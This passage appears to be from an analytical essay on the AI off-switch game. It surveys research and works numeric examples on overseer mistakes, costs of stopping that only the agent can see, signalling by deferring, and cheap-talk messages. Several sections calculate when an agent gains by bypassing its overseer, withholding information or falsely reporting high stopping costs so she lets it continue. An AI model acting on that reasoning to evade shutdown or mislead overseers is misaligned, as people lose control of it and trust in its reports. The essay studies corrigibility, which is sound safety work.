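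In terms of Theorem 2, the car's uncertainty σ is small and the toddler's decisions hardly vary with D, so the steepness term is tiny. That leaves the overruling term, |m| times the chance that the toddler presses the switch. The theorem also implies that a machine gains nothing by deferring if its overseer is, on average, no more likely to allow an action when the action gets better. It is hard to be confident that a toddler is any more likely to allow better actions.

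The danger of stopping strengthens the toddler example. A child who switches off the car on a fast road leaves it in traffic, which raises the average advantage m of continuing. When m is exactly zero, the robot is indifferent between acting and stopping, and asking a noisily rational overseer is optimal however noisy she is. In the car, the danger of stopping moves m further above zero, so the child's mistakes do more harm.

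However, the noise model makes large mistakes rare by construction, so it poorly describes an overseer who forgets the cost of stopping and can make such mistakes routinely. Suppose finishing a job would lose 1 point and halting it would lose 100. A noisily rational overseer with β = 10 would halt it about once in 20,000 times. An overseer who ignores the cost would halt it every time, losing 99 points more than if the job had finished.

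### When the payoff for being off is uncertain too

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) replaces the fixed zero with the utility of the status quo, which the overseer weighs against the utility of a new option. In its example, the robot proposes a new risotto recipe, and the overseer can switch the robot off and keep the best recipe she knows. She perceives both utilities with normally distributed errors and chooses the option that seems better. The robot has to estimate both utilities from a record of her earlier choices.

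This is a natural way to model an overseer who is unsure what stopping would cost, because being off now has a utility that she can misperceive. If the robot knows the cost and V follows the earlier bell curve, their formula for the value of deferring gives a limit on how wrong she can be before deferring stops beating bypassing. At a cost of 10, the error in her comparison of the two payoffs must have a standard deviation below about 8.8. At a cost of 20, the limit is about 4.7.

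Benavoli and colleagues find that a robot should never disable its switch if the overseer is rational. If she makes mistakes, deferring can be the best choice only if the robot is uncertain about her utility, and even then whether it is best depends on the numbers. They reach similar conclusions for an overseer whose mistakes are not random. She can't tell two options apart when their utilities differ by less than some limit, and the robot applies a small penalty when she is undecided.

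They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot saw 30 of the overseer's noisy choices and then decided what to do. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utilities, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to her. Robots that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did. A robot with single estimates of V and c likewise has no reason to defer, because it has already worked out whether she should stop it and would treat any disagreement as her mistake.

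### An overseer who sometimes wants the opposite

Wängberg and colleagues analyze the game with ordinary game theory, which assumes rational players. Their overseer makes the better choice with probability p and the worse one otherwise. Since she has only two choices, each mistake is the opposite of the right decision, so they can replace her with a rational person who sometimes has the opposite preferences. After drawing U_a, Nature draws whether the overseer wants what is good or bad for her. If she wants what is bad for her, she and the robot play a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

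Benavoli and colleagues object that a human who minimizes her own utility is counterintuitive. Such a human is certainly an odd model of an overseer who has forgotten about the split records. That overseer wants the same thing as the agent, and she behaves like a rational player of a slightly different game, in which stopping is free.

The value of deferring in this model is the sum of two products:

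- the probability that the action is good × the probability that she then allows it × the average gain
- the probability that the action is bad × the probability that she then allows it × the average loss, which is a negative number.

(The main theorem in the paper has a misprint in the loss term, which uses the probability that she is right about a bad action. The proof correctly uses the probability that she is wrong.)

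Wängberg and colleagues present this as a result for "arbitrary belief and irrationality distributions". But multiplying the average gain by the probability that she allows a good action assumes that she is as likely to halt a very good action as a slightly good one. If she misjudges the cost of stopping, however, she halts only those good actions that are close to the line between good and bad.

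In the bell-curve example with c = 10 and an overseer who ignores the cost, the actions she should allow are better than stopping by 12.9 on average, but those she wrongly halts are better by only 5.4. The formula uses the 12.9 average for the wrongly halted actions too, which makes deferring look 3.56 worse than bypassing when it is only 1.01 worse. It also puts the break-even cost at about 5 instead of 7.98. At costs between those two figures, a robot using the formula would bypass the overseer when it would do better to defer to her.

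### Misleading answers

Neth adds a different source of error to the hotel example. Robbie may mishear Harriet, or she may lie about what she wants, deceive herself, or give a misleading answer for strategic reasons. Robbie therefore acts on the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever Harriet would truly prefer.

Take the earlier case in which Robbie is 90% sure that Harriet would like the hotel. Its value to her averages 45 if she would like it and −5 if she wouldn't. Deferring is therefore worth

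0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

and booking without asking is worth 40. Deferring is better only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

Suppose that Robbie has already paid a deposit of 5, which Harriet will lose if they drop the plan. Both know about the deposit, and Harriet takes it into account when she answers. The advantage of booking over stopping now runs from −5 to 95. On the rescaled payoffs, deferring is worth 45.125 − 45.25ε and booking is worth 45, so the limit on ε below which deferring is better falls to 0.125/45.25, or about 0.28%.

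| Deposit | Gain from asking if no answers are wrong | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 in 82 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 1 in 362 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 1 in 2,402 |

At a deposit of 10 or more, Harriet would never want to cancel, so asking her is a loss if she ever wrongly says "no", however rarely. The deposit leaves fewer situations in which a "no" would help her, so a given error rate does more harm relative to the good asking can do, even though she has judged the cost correctly in all of these cases.

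Neth explains that asking can be a mistake, despite Good's theorem about free information, because deferring gives Robbie information but also takes away the ability to hear "no" and book anyway. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, while hearing the overseer's answer and then deciding is worth 40, because Robbie would book whatever she said. A robot can therefore be willing to listen to its overseer but unwilling to let her decide.

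Neth argues that no error rate above zero is safe for every robot, because however low the rate, a confident enough Robbie would refuse to defer. This answers the objection that an error rate above 1% is too pessimistic for a simple question.

Overseers probably make errors more often on long tasks. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, study games in which a robot can propose a plan with many steps. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of games in which a robot learns what a person wants while helping her.) The paper's example is an overseer who wrongly halts a good plan 10% of the time. Freedman and Gleave argue that this rate would grow with the length of the plan, since people find long, complicated plans hard to evaluate. The consequences of abandoning a plan halfway are probably among the harder parts to evaluate.

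In the records example, a 10% rate of wrong halts makes asking a net loss only if halting loses a lot of time. If she always catches a garbled move, asking still gains half a day on average when a halt loses 4 days. When a halt loses 5 days, asking loses 0.05 days on average, because wrongly halting an accurate move now loses 11 days, while rightly halting a garbled one saves only 1. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about small, simple steps, but this takes up more of her time.

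### Can the robot tell when she is wrong?

Perhaps none of this should worry us, because a robot that models its overseer's mistakes correctly bypasses her only when doing so is better for her on average. She would be glad, on reflection, that the car ignored the toddler. A theorem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) supports this reply. The paper studies a robot that infers what a person wants from her orders and can then obey or not. If its model is correct, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it obeys every order if and only if the person is rational.

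I think the reply is right about a robot with a correct model, and that this is a much bigger condition than it sounds.

The robot needs the right V, the right c and the right account of how the overseer decides, but the off-switch game was supposed to work without the designers having to get these right.

Suppose the overseer always halts a garbled move, and the records agent believes that halting costs 8 days. The agent concludes that she is ignoring the cost and bypasses her, expecting to save one day on average. If halting really costs 2 days, she was right to halt. Deferring would have been worth 2 days on average, and the agent has lost that and disabled the switch as well. She halts garbled moves whether the cost is 2 days or 8, so watching her can't settle which of them has the cost wrong. The agent bypasses her if its own estimate of c is above 6 and defers if it is below.

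An agent that is unsure about c can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it thinks there is a 75% chance that halting costs 2 and a 25% chance that it costs 20. The smaller chance of a high cost raises the average to 6.5, so if the agent also believes that she ignores the cost, it bypasses her even though it thinks her decision is probably correct.

Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong. Each option had a set of features that the person might care about. Robots whose models left out some relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and could end up doing worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. The cost of stopping is easy to leave out of a model, so the robot may miss a cost that the person sees. It may also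 count a cost that doesn't exist.

They also found that the theoretically optimal robot's behavior depends on how rational it estimates the person to be. A simpler robot, which just picks the preferences that best explain the person's orders, acts the same way whatever level of rationality it assumes. They recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better, which raises the question of how much would be lost by obeying.

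Designers could instead build the robot to assume that its overseer never makes mistakes. It would then always defer, but Freedman and Gleave point out that if the overseer approved a plan with subtle harms, the robot would wrongly conclude that she wanted them. Neth doubts that anyone would use such a robot for important work, since many tasks require an accurate picture of how people behave, including when they mislead.

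Neth also gives the most direct answer to the claim that a robot overrides its overseer only when that helps. The robot's reasoning looks acceptable from the outside if the robot started with sensible beliefs, but it can look terrible otherwise. The game appealed because designers who couldn't write down a person's preferences could rely on the robot to defer, but writing down the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth borrows Russell's example of a robot whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough in the plan and thinks people might answer misleadingly, it goes ahead without asking.

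A programming error can have the same effect as strange beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the overseer knows which. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot then assigns the risky option a higher value in either case, so it takes that option whatever she tells it, even if she orders it to shut down. The faulty robot meets the −50 case 5% of the time, which subtracts 2.5 from the average result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever she does.

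If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the overseer can get an average payoff of 0.9 by asking for the safe option and shutting down any robot that ignores her. But in a version where the faulty robot can avoid the switch, it does, partly because it knows that people sometimes give the wrong order. Carey argues for a shutdown module that is small enough for engineers to verify and keeps working when the rest of the robot's beliefs are wrong.

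## What happens when only the robot can see the cost of stopping?

When only the robot can see what would be lost by stopping, it can have a reason to bypass even an overseer who correctly weighs everything she can see, because she will still halt some jobs that she would let finish if she knew what the robot knows.

The original game rules out a cost of stopping that only the robot can see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the overseer knows U_a, so she also knows every cost that goes into it. They leave for later work the case where she is unsure what the robot plans to do.

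### A game in which neither player sees everything

The partially observable off-switch game drops the assumption that the overseer knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues argue that people worry about shutdown mainly because of very capable machines, and that such machines may well see more than their overseers, through extra sensors or faster computation. The assumption is therefore weakest in the cases that matter most. In their game, Nature first draws a state, and each player gets an observation that may reveal part of it. The players then have the same choices as in the original game. Both receive u_a(S) if the action goes through in state S, and u_o(S) if it doesn't.

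So u_a is V and u_o is −c. The players know the rules, the payoffs in every state and how likely each state is, but they don't know which state they are in.

A policy specifies what a player does for each thing it might observe. An optimal policy pair is a policy for the robot and one for the overseer that together give the highest possible average payoff. Both players have the same payoff, so they never disagree about which pair is best. Here, "the robot should defer" means that it defers in an optimal pair. Garber and colleagues prove that any optimal pair involving random choices is a mixture of optimal pairs that don't, so they can leave randomness out.

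The overseer may not know D, so she can't always let the robot continue exactly when D is at least zero. She is now rational only in the weaker sense that she picks whichever option has the higher expected payoff given what she knows.

### The hidden cost moves into D

Stopping can still have a payoff of zero, because the proof of the rescaling doesn't depend on what anyone can see. But the payoff of finishing is then D = V + c, so an overseer who doesn't know the stopping cost c doesn't know that payoff, even if she knows V exactly. The payoff table obscures this, because its row of zeros makes stopping look like the one outcome she can be sure about and the action look like the only source of uncertainty. She might conclude that she only has to inspect the robot's work.

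Theorem 1 requires an overseer who acts on D, which she can do only if she knows enough about the cost of stopping. The payoff of switching off can be set to zero "without loss of generality" as a choice of scale, but no choice of scale can give her that knowledge. If the payoff of finishing were set to zero instead, the payoff of stopping would combine V and c, and she would still be missing the same fact.

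### A cost that only the agent can see

Suppose the agent is halfway through moving the customer records. The overseer has looked at a sample of the moved records and can tell whether the copying is accurate (V = 6) or garbled (V = −6). The agent can't tell, but it knows whether the old system has kept the records that have already moved. If it has, staff can go back to the old system and halting does no harm, so c = 0. If the old system deletes each record once it has moved, c = 10. The two facts are independent and each is equally likely to go either way, so the four possible states are equally likely.

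| D = V + c | Stopping is free (c = 0) | Stopping is costly (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate copying (V = 6) | 6 | 16 |
| Garbled copying (V = −6) | −6 | 4 |

The overseer knows whether the move is garbled, and the agent knows whether stopping it loses anything. Of the four possible states, halting is right only when the move is garbled and stopping it loses nothing.

If the agent always defers, the overseer lets it finish when the copying is accurate. When the copying is garbled, D is either −6 or 4, an average of −1, so she halts it. Always deferring is therefore worth (6 + 16)/4 = 5.5. If the agent instead bypasses her when c = 10 and defers when c = 0, she still halts the garbled move with c = 0, but the other three moves finish. The average is then (6 + 0 + 16 + 4)/4 = 6.5, the most any plan can achieve. Always bypassing her is worth 5.

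An overseer who cannot see the cost of stopping makes the same decisions as one who always puts it at its average of 5. When the true cost is 10, that estimate is too low, so the robot has a reason to get round her, just as it would if she had carelessly underrated the cost. Here, though, 5 is the right estimate for her to use.

Deferring and bypassing differ only when she halts the robot, so the robot needs to consider only those cases. When c = 10, the only such case is the garbled move, where D = 4. Deferring would lose those 4 points half the time, so it is worth 8, while bypassing is worth 10.

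The best plan depends on who knows what:

| Who can see c (the overseer always sees V) | Best average payoff | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer | 6.5 | Always defers |
| Nobody | 5.5 | Always defers |
| Only the agent | 6.5 | Defers if c = 0, bypasses her if c = 10 |

If nobody sees the cost, the agent defers and the company loses a point. If only the agent sees it, the company recovers that point, but the overseer has no say half the time. If the overseer sees it, the company gets the full 6.5 and she can still switch the agent off. The obvious remedy is for the agent to tell her the cost, but whether that works depends on what it can say and whether she can rely on it.

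The agent may bypass the overseer even if costly stops are rare. If c is 10 with a small probability q, and 0 otherwise, bypassing her in the costly cases adds 2q to the average payoff. At q = 1% that is only 0.02, which a designer looking at averages might ignore. But the agent acts after it has seen c. When c is 10, it compares 10 for bypassing with 8 for deferring, however rare such cases are, so it could bypass her even after deferring 99 times in a row.

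### When one player knows everything the other knows

The first two rows of that table are examples of a general result. Garber and colleagues call one player's observations redundant if they add no information about the state beyond what the other player observes. By their Proposition 4.3, some optimal pair has the robot always defer when the robot's observations are redundant, and some optimal pair has it never defer when the overseer's are. The better-informed player can make the decision alone because the other has no information to add.

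This extends Theorem 1, since the overseer no longer has to see the whole state. In the second row of the table, neither she nor the agent knows the cost c. That lowers the payoff, but she is still better informed than the agent, so the agent still defers to her.

The full paper also proves a version of the result for particular observations. If the robot can tell from what it sees that the overseer already knows what it has seen, it can safely defer in those cases, whatever it does in others. The records agent could therefore defer on costly jobs if it knew that an engineer had already told the overseer about the deletions.

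Trouble starts when each player knows something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues illustrate this with the File Deletion Game. A user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two versions, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs for running the code are as follows, and not running it scores zero:

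| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (crashes her computer) |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should say no on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and yes on version 2.0, where it averages 2. The average payoff is then 1. The assistant can raise this to 7/4 by running the old code straight away and asking only about the new code. The old code can at worst fail, so it is worth running without asking her, but the new code might crash her machine, and she knows whether it will.

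In this story the assistant has private information about the action, and stopping really does leave things as they were, whereas in the records example the agent has private information about stopping. The theory treats the two cases alike because only D enters the calculation. So an overseer can thoroughly check everything the robot has done and still not know the decisive fact.

### When a hidden cost makes no difference

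The robot can still do best by deferring to the overseer when the cost of stopping varies from job to job and she can't see it. Suppose c is 0 or 4 instead of 0 or 10. Then D is 6 or 10 for accurate copying, and −6 or −2 for garbled copying. She should halt every garbled move whatever the cost, and she does. Always deferring is worth 4, the most any plan can achieve, while bypassing her only when c = 4 is worth 3.5.

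The hidden cost leads to wrong decisions only if it can change the sign of D. Always deferring gives the right decision in every state exactly when what the overseer observes always settles whether continuing is better or worse than stopping, and then no other plan can beat it. If D is positive in one state and negative in another that looks the same to her, she will sometimes be wrong. For the garbled records, D = c − 6, so the cost c has to be below 6 in some states and above 6 in others. If she knew only that c was between 7 and 400, she would be unsure of D by hundreds of points but would still always make the right choice.

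She may also be able to work out the hidden cost from what she does see. If the old system deleted records only when the copying was accurate, an accurate copy would always have c = 10 and a garbled one c = 0. She could then tell from her sample whether D is 16 or −6, and decide correctly without seeing the cost.

Another game in the paper shows that the overseer can decide correctly knowing only the sign of D. The state is a pair of numbers, each 1 or 2. The action is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. When each player sees one number, the best they can do is an average of 3/4, and the robot acts without asking half the time. If instead the robot sees nothing and the overseer learns only whether the numbers differ, which gives her the sign of D, the average rises to 1 and the robot always defers, although neither player knows either number. In the records example, she would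 need to know only whether c is above 6.

A change in the sign of D is necessary for bypassing the overseer to beat deferring to her, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose a third kind of copy is possible, so badly damaged that finishing is worth −20, and all three kinds are equally likely. If c is 0 or 10 as before, garbled copies have D = −6 or D = 4, and the overseer wrongly stops them when c = 10. But an agent that bypassed her whenever c = 10 would also complete the badly damaged copies, for which D = −10. Always deferring is worth 3.67, while bypassing her at c = 10 is worth 2.67. No plan beats always deferring, even though an overseer who could see both facts would average 4.33. The appendix to the paper has a larger game of the same kind. For three of the overseer's four possible observations, the right decision depends on something only the robot sees, but as long as the players can't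 exchange messages, the robot does best to wait every time.

A robot with private information bypasses a careful overseer only if that information lets it identify cases in which her decisions to stop it do more harm than good on average.

### Waiting as a signal

So far the overseer has treated the agent's question as a plain request. But if the agent asks only in some circumstances, she can learn something from being asked.

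Suppose the cost of stopping is equally likely to be 0 or 16. D is then 6 or 22 for accurate copying, and −6 or 10 for garbled copying. Garbled copying has an average D of 2, so an overseer who knows only that the copy is garbled lets the agent finish. If the agent always defers, she never stops it, and the average payoff is 8, the same as if the agent always bypassed her. The switch works and she uses it sensibly, but the agent still finishes the one move in four that should be stopped.

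The agent could instead wait only when c = 0 and go ahead without asking when c = 16. If the overseer knows this, its question tells her that stopping is free, and she halts the garbled copy. The average payoff rises to 9.5, the highest possible. This works only if both players follow the same convention:

| | She reads nothing into the question | She takes it to mean that stopping is free |
|---|---|---|
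| The agent always waits | 8 | 7 |
| The agent waits only when stopping is free | 8 | 9.5 |

From the top left, neither player can reach the better result alone. If the agent starts asking selectively and she doesn't notice, nothing improves. If she starts to take questions as a sign that stopping is free while the agent is still asking about everything, she halts garbled moves that should have finished, and the average drops to 7. This problem did not arise at c = 0 or 10, because she halted garbled moves whether or not she inferred anything from the question.

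Garber and colleagues describe waiting as implicit communication, which can give the overseer one bit of information, equivalent to a yes or no. In the File Deletion Game, a user who knows the assistant's policy can deduce from its question that the code is for version 2.0, but she would give the same answers without this deduction.

Tong studies a case where the overseer needs information that only the robot has. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. For an operator who cares about such accidents, the grab is worth −840 if the bracket is failing and 430 if it is sound. She puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30%, so on average the grab looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 to her. If the robot asks and she draws no conclusion from being asked, she says yes. Asking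 also lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the grab brings down the stack 70% of the time.

If both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question serves as a warning and the operator stops the grab. Although the robot thinks there is only an even chance that this operator minds accidents, this convention is worth 96 more on average than never asking. The robot should then ask about any hazard if the chance that the operator minds is above about 12%, however likely a hazard was beforehand. Without the convention, asking is useful only if she also already thinks a hazard is more than about 34% likely.

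In the warehouse, a hidden flaw in the action makes D lower than the overseer thinks, so the robot wants a halt that she won't give. With the records agent, a hidden cost of stopping makes D higher than she thinks, so the robot wants to avoid a halt that she would give. In the off-switch game, the robot could also avoid the accident by dropping the plan on its own, but Tong's robot can't do that.

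Tong suggests designing interfaces so that questions are credible, or rare enough to be informative. A rare question is easier to read as a warning than one of fifty routine requests in a day. But under the convention in the records example, questions are informative because the agent skips the overseer in all the costly cases, which reduces her control.

People may not read such signals at all. Garber and colleagues also analyze an overseer who ignores the robot's choice and decides only from what she can see. They cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps about each other's choices. Computing the best joint plan is also hard. They prove that deciding whether any pair of policies reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no efficient method for it is known. If the overseer ignores the signal, both players' best policies are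 easy to compute.

### Better information can mean less deference

Garber and colleagues show that telling the overseer a little more, or the robot a little less, can make the robot defer less. This can happen even though the robot keeps deferring when the overseer is well informed and may stop when it is well informed itself.

Their example for the overseer (Proposition 4.9) is a variant of the File Deletion Game with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code. The assistant sees the type. Running the code has these payoffs:

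| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the user can see only the first digit of her version. She says no if it is a 1, because the code is then bad for her on average, and yes if it is a 2. The assistant does best to ask about both types, and the average payoff is 1.

Then she learns the full version number. She still says no on 1.0 and yes on 2.0, but on 1.1 the average is now 0.5, so she says yes. Her answers on type B code are now right in all three versions, because she approves it in the two where it works and refuses it in the one where it does serious damage. Her answers on type A code get worse, because she refuses it on 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves it on 1.1, where it fails. Over the three versions, asking about type A code now gives a total payoff of 1, while running it without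 asking gives 2. The assistant's best plan is therefore to ask only about type B, which gives an average payoff of 4/3.

The payoff from always asking would also have risen, from 1 to 7/6, so the user's extra knowledge made her a better overseer overall. But it helped her with one type of code and misled her about the other, and the assistant could tell which was which. This gave the assistant a reason to stop asking about half of its work.

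In the example for Proposition 4.11, the robot is an assistant that offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only the programmer knows which. The fix is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. An assistant that can tell all three levels apart asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many, since the fix then helps both novices and experts. If it can't distinguish some bugs from many, going ahead is better on average than asking in both cases, so it asks only when there are few. The average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3, and the programmer has less say.

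An agent can also defer less when it knows more, as the records example shows. Garber and colleagues explain why there is no general rule. The players can let the action through only in certain sets of states, which depend on what each player can see. New information makes new sets available, and the best of them may require more waiting or less. The effect is predictable only when one player knows everything the other does. Giving the overseer a better dashboard therefore provides little assurance that the records agent will defer, unless the dashboard lets the overseer determine the sign of D.

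In optimal play, more information never lowers the average payoff, even when it lowers deference. But it can lower the payoff when the overseer ignores the robot's signals. In one of the paper's games there are three equally likely situations, and the robot sees a separate fact that is equally likely to be A or B. The action is worth 1 in the first situation and −4 in the third, whatever the fact is. In the second it is worth 2 under A and −3 under B. An overseer who can only recognize the third situation says yes in the other two, where the action is worth 0.25 on average. The robot then asks under A and switches itself off under B, for an average of 1/2. An overseer who can tell all three apart says no in the second, where the average is −0.5, so the action is never taken when it is worth 2. The robot then does best by asking every time, for an average of 1/3.

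The robot would therefore prefer her to have less information. If it could choose what to show her, it would have a reason to withhold information even though it wants only what is good for her. She could avoid this by noticing that the robot asks only under A, because an overseer who sees everything and knows this also reaches 1/2.

### How far the results go

The paper's results show what is possible under its stated assumptions. Asking doesn't lower the payoff, the two players have exactly the same payoff, the game lasts one round, and the overseer is rational (apart from the analysis of one who ignores signals). The paper also studies only the best available policies, so a robot trained by a method that doesn't find them could defer more or less than the theory predicts. Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples are "natural", meaning whether such situations come up often.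 The same doubt applies to the records example, which is interesting only if the costs fall on either side of 6.

They add that the shared payoff may not capture everything the overseer wants. People have preferences that a single payoff function can't express, and she might value keeping control for its own sake. She might therefore reject a policy pair that maximizes the shared payoff, so the 6.5 in the records example isn't enough to conclude that the agent ought to bypass her.

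Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids the problem by giving the agent a separate reward for waiting that outweighs anything it could gain from the task. The game is otherwise the same, with the payoff for stopping written as u_o(S). The agent always defers, regardless of what it or the human knows. In the records example, it would accept 5.5 instead of 6.5.

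Nayebi also proves that the agent leaves people no worse off on average if the overseer halts it whenever stopping looks better to her and stopping at once has an average payoff of at least zero. If we measure from the day before the move began, stopping at once averages −5, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the records agent. The payoff condition always holds if we rescale each state so that stopping is worth zero. But "no worse off" then means compared with stopping immediately, which could still leave the company's records split between two systems.

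## Can the robot fix this by telling the overseer what stopping would cost?

It can, if the overseer has good reason to believe the message. In the records example with a hidden cost, one message is enough: "stopping now would lose records." Suppose the agent always waits for her decision, and sends the message exactly when the old system has been deleting what it copies (c = 10). If the copying is garbled, she knows that D is 4 when the message arrives and lets the agent finish, and she knows that D is −6 when no message arrives and halts it. The average payoff is (6 + 16 + 0 + 4)/4 = 6.5, the most any plan can achieve, so the agent has no reason to get round her.

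A message can even do better than bypassing the overseer. When some copies were so badly damaged that finishing was worth −20, no plan without a message beat always deferring, which averaged 3.67. The message raises the average to 4.33, because the overseer can let a garbled copy finish when stopping would be worse and still halt a ruined one.

Garber and colleagues prove a general version. In their game with messages, each player makes its observations and then sends one message from a fixed list before anyone acts. Messages don't affect the payoffs. If the robot's list has at least as many messages as the robot has possible observations, then in some optimal plan the robot always defers (Corollary 5.6). Once the robot has reported everything it sees, it knows nothing that the overseer doesn't, so she can make the decision alone.

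The corollary also implies that if the overseer can report everything she sees, some optimal plan has the robot never defer. She could tell the records agent that the copying is garbled and let it decide, and the average payoff would again be 6.5. Because the payoff is the same whoever does the reporting, a designer who wants people to keep control has to make sure the information goes to them.

### Too few messages

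Giving the robot more messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, because the players can ignore the extra ones. But it can make the robot defer less, as Garber and colleagues show in Proposition 5.7. The example below is adapted from theirs. The robot sees a letter, the overseer sees a number, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. Stopping scores 0, and continuing scores:

| Overseer sees | Robot sees A | Robot sees B | Robot sees C |
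|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the robot can't send messages, the overseer should say yes only when she sees a 4. Always deferring is then worth 5 on average, while going ahead without asking on C would be worth 4.92.

With two messages, the robot can use one for A and the other for B, where a wrong decision does the most damage, and the overseer can then answer correctly in both cases. That leaves no message for C. If the robot reuses B's message for C, she can't tell the two apart, and always deferring is worth 6.5 on average. Going ahead on C without asking raises the average to 6.58, so that is the best plan, even though the robot always deferred when it had no messages. With a third message, the robot always defers again and the average rises to 6.92.

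(In the original version, the 3 in the table is effectively a 2. Always deferring then ties for best when the robot has two messages, so the example doesn't quite prove the proposition. The small change breaks the tie.)

The robot in this example still defers two thirds of the time. Making A and B rarer and raising their stakes in proportion can make deference arbitrarily rare. The paper also shows that giving the overseer fewer messages can reduce deference (Proposition 5.8).

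A status panel with two or three fixed codes limits what an agent can tell the overseer. The agent may do best to save the codes for serious cases and act alone in the others. Free text can convey far more, but someone still has to read it.

### Messages that the overseer doesn't act on

Even a complete and honest report is useless if it doesn't change what the overseer does. Tong's warehouse robot, for example, knows that the shelf bracket is failing, but it doesn't ask the operator because asking costs 100 and the operator would say yes anyway.

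When the operator reads the question as a warning, the gain is 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. A hazard exists 30% of the time, and there is an even chance that this operator minds accidents, in which case stopping the grab saves 840. Asking the question reduces the payoff by 100, whether or not she minds accidents.

Tong also studies how an operator who ignores the robot's questions might come to trust them. The operator can learn from accidents, because a failing bracket leads to a dropped item or a toppled stack in 90% of grabs and a sound one never does. If the bracket is failing, she finds out after about 1.1 grabs on average. For an operator who minds accidents, each of those grabs has an average value of −840.

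Alternatively, the robot can ask before the operator is ready to listen. It loses 100 by asking if she answers yes, but if she knows that it asks only about hazards, she will be certain of the hazard by the next round and can stop the grab from then on. Tong shows that this is better than going ahead every time if the chance that the operator minds accidents is high enough. If payoffs one round later count for 90% as much as payoffs now, that chance has to be above about 13%, compared with 12% when she responds to the question at once.

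Learning from experience works less well for the consequences of stopping. The operator sees what happens when a grab goes ahead, so she soon finds out if she wrongly dismissed a hazard. But the overseer of the records agent sees the consequences of stopping only when she stops it. If she believes a warning and lets the agent finish, she never finds out whether the warning was true, so an agent could exaggerate the consequences for years without producing any evidence against itself.

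If the overseer ignores an honest robot's warnings, the robot is back in the game without messages, where it does best to bypass her, if it can, on jobs where stopping would cause a loss.

### An agent that wants to finish regardless

Suppose the agent can't bypass the switch, but a fault in its objective makes it want to finish every job. It has nothing to gain from telling the truth, so it always reports that stopping would be costly. The average payoff to the company then depends on the agent and on whether the overseer believes it:

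| | She believes the reports | She ignores the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Agent that always reports a high cost | 5 | 5.5 |

If she believes the false reports, she lets every move finish, including the garbled ones that could have been stopped without loss. The company then averages 5, the same as if the agent always bypassed her. The switch still works, and her decisions are sensible given the information she has, but the agent's false reports have in effect disabled it.

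If the overseer doesn't know whether her agent is honest or faulty, she does better on average by believing its reports when the chance that it is honest is above one third. Compared with ignoring the reports, believing them gains 1 point if the agent is honest and loses half a point if it is faulty.

That low bar depends on costly stops being common. In the example, half of all stops are costly. If only one in twenty were, the chance that the agent is honest would have to be above about 96% for her to do better by believing its warnings. Nearly all the warnings from a faulty agent would be false, and she would lose 6 points each time she believed one on a garbled move. By the same arithmetic, she does better to ignore a well-meaning but careless agent if it reports a high cost in more than about 4% of the cases where stopping is free.

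Asking for a number instead of a yes or no doesn't help against the faulty agent. If finishing the job would do 20 points of damage, the agent can report that stopping would do 25.

### Cheap talk

Economists call messages like these cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The paper is about firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. Talking beforehand helps the firms coordinate to some extent, but they can't coordinate fully if their interests conflict even slightly. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that economists are wrong to assume, as they sometimes do, that talk leads to efficient outcomes or that nobody should ever believe it.

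In the table above, an honest agent and an overseer who believes it get the best possible result, but the same trust in a faulty agent makes her switch useless. Even with an honest agent, there is a stable outcome in which the messages carry no information. If she ignores every report, the agent has no reason to word its reports carefully, and she is right to ignore careless reports.

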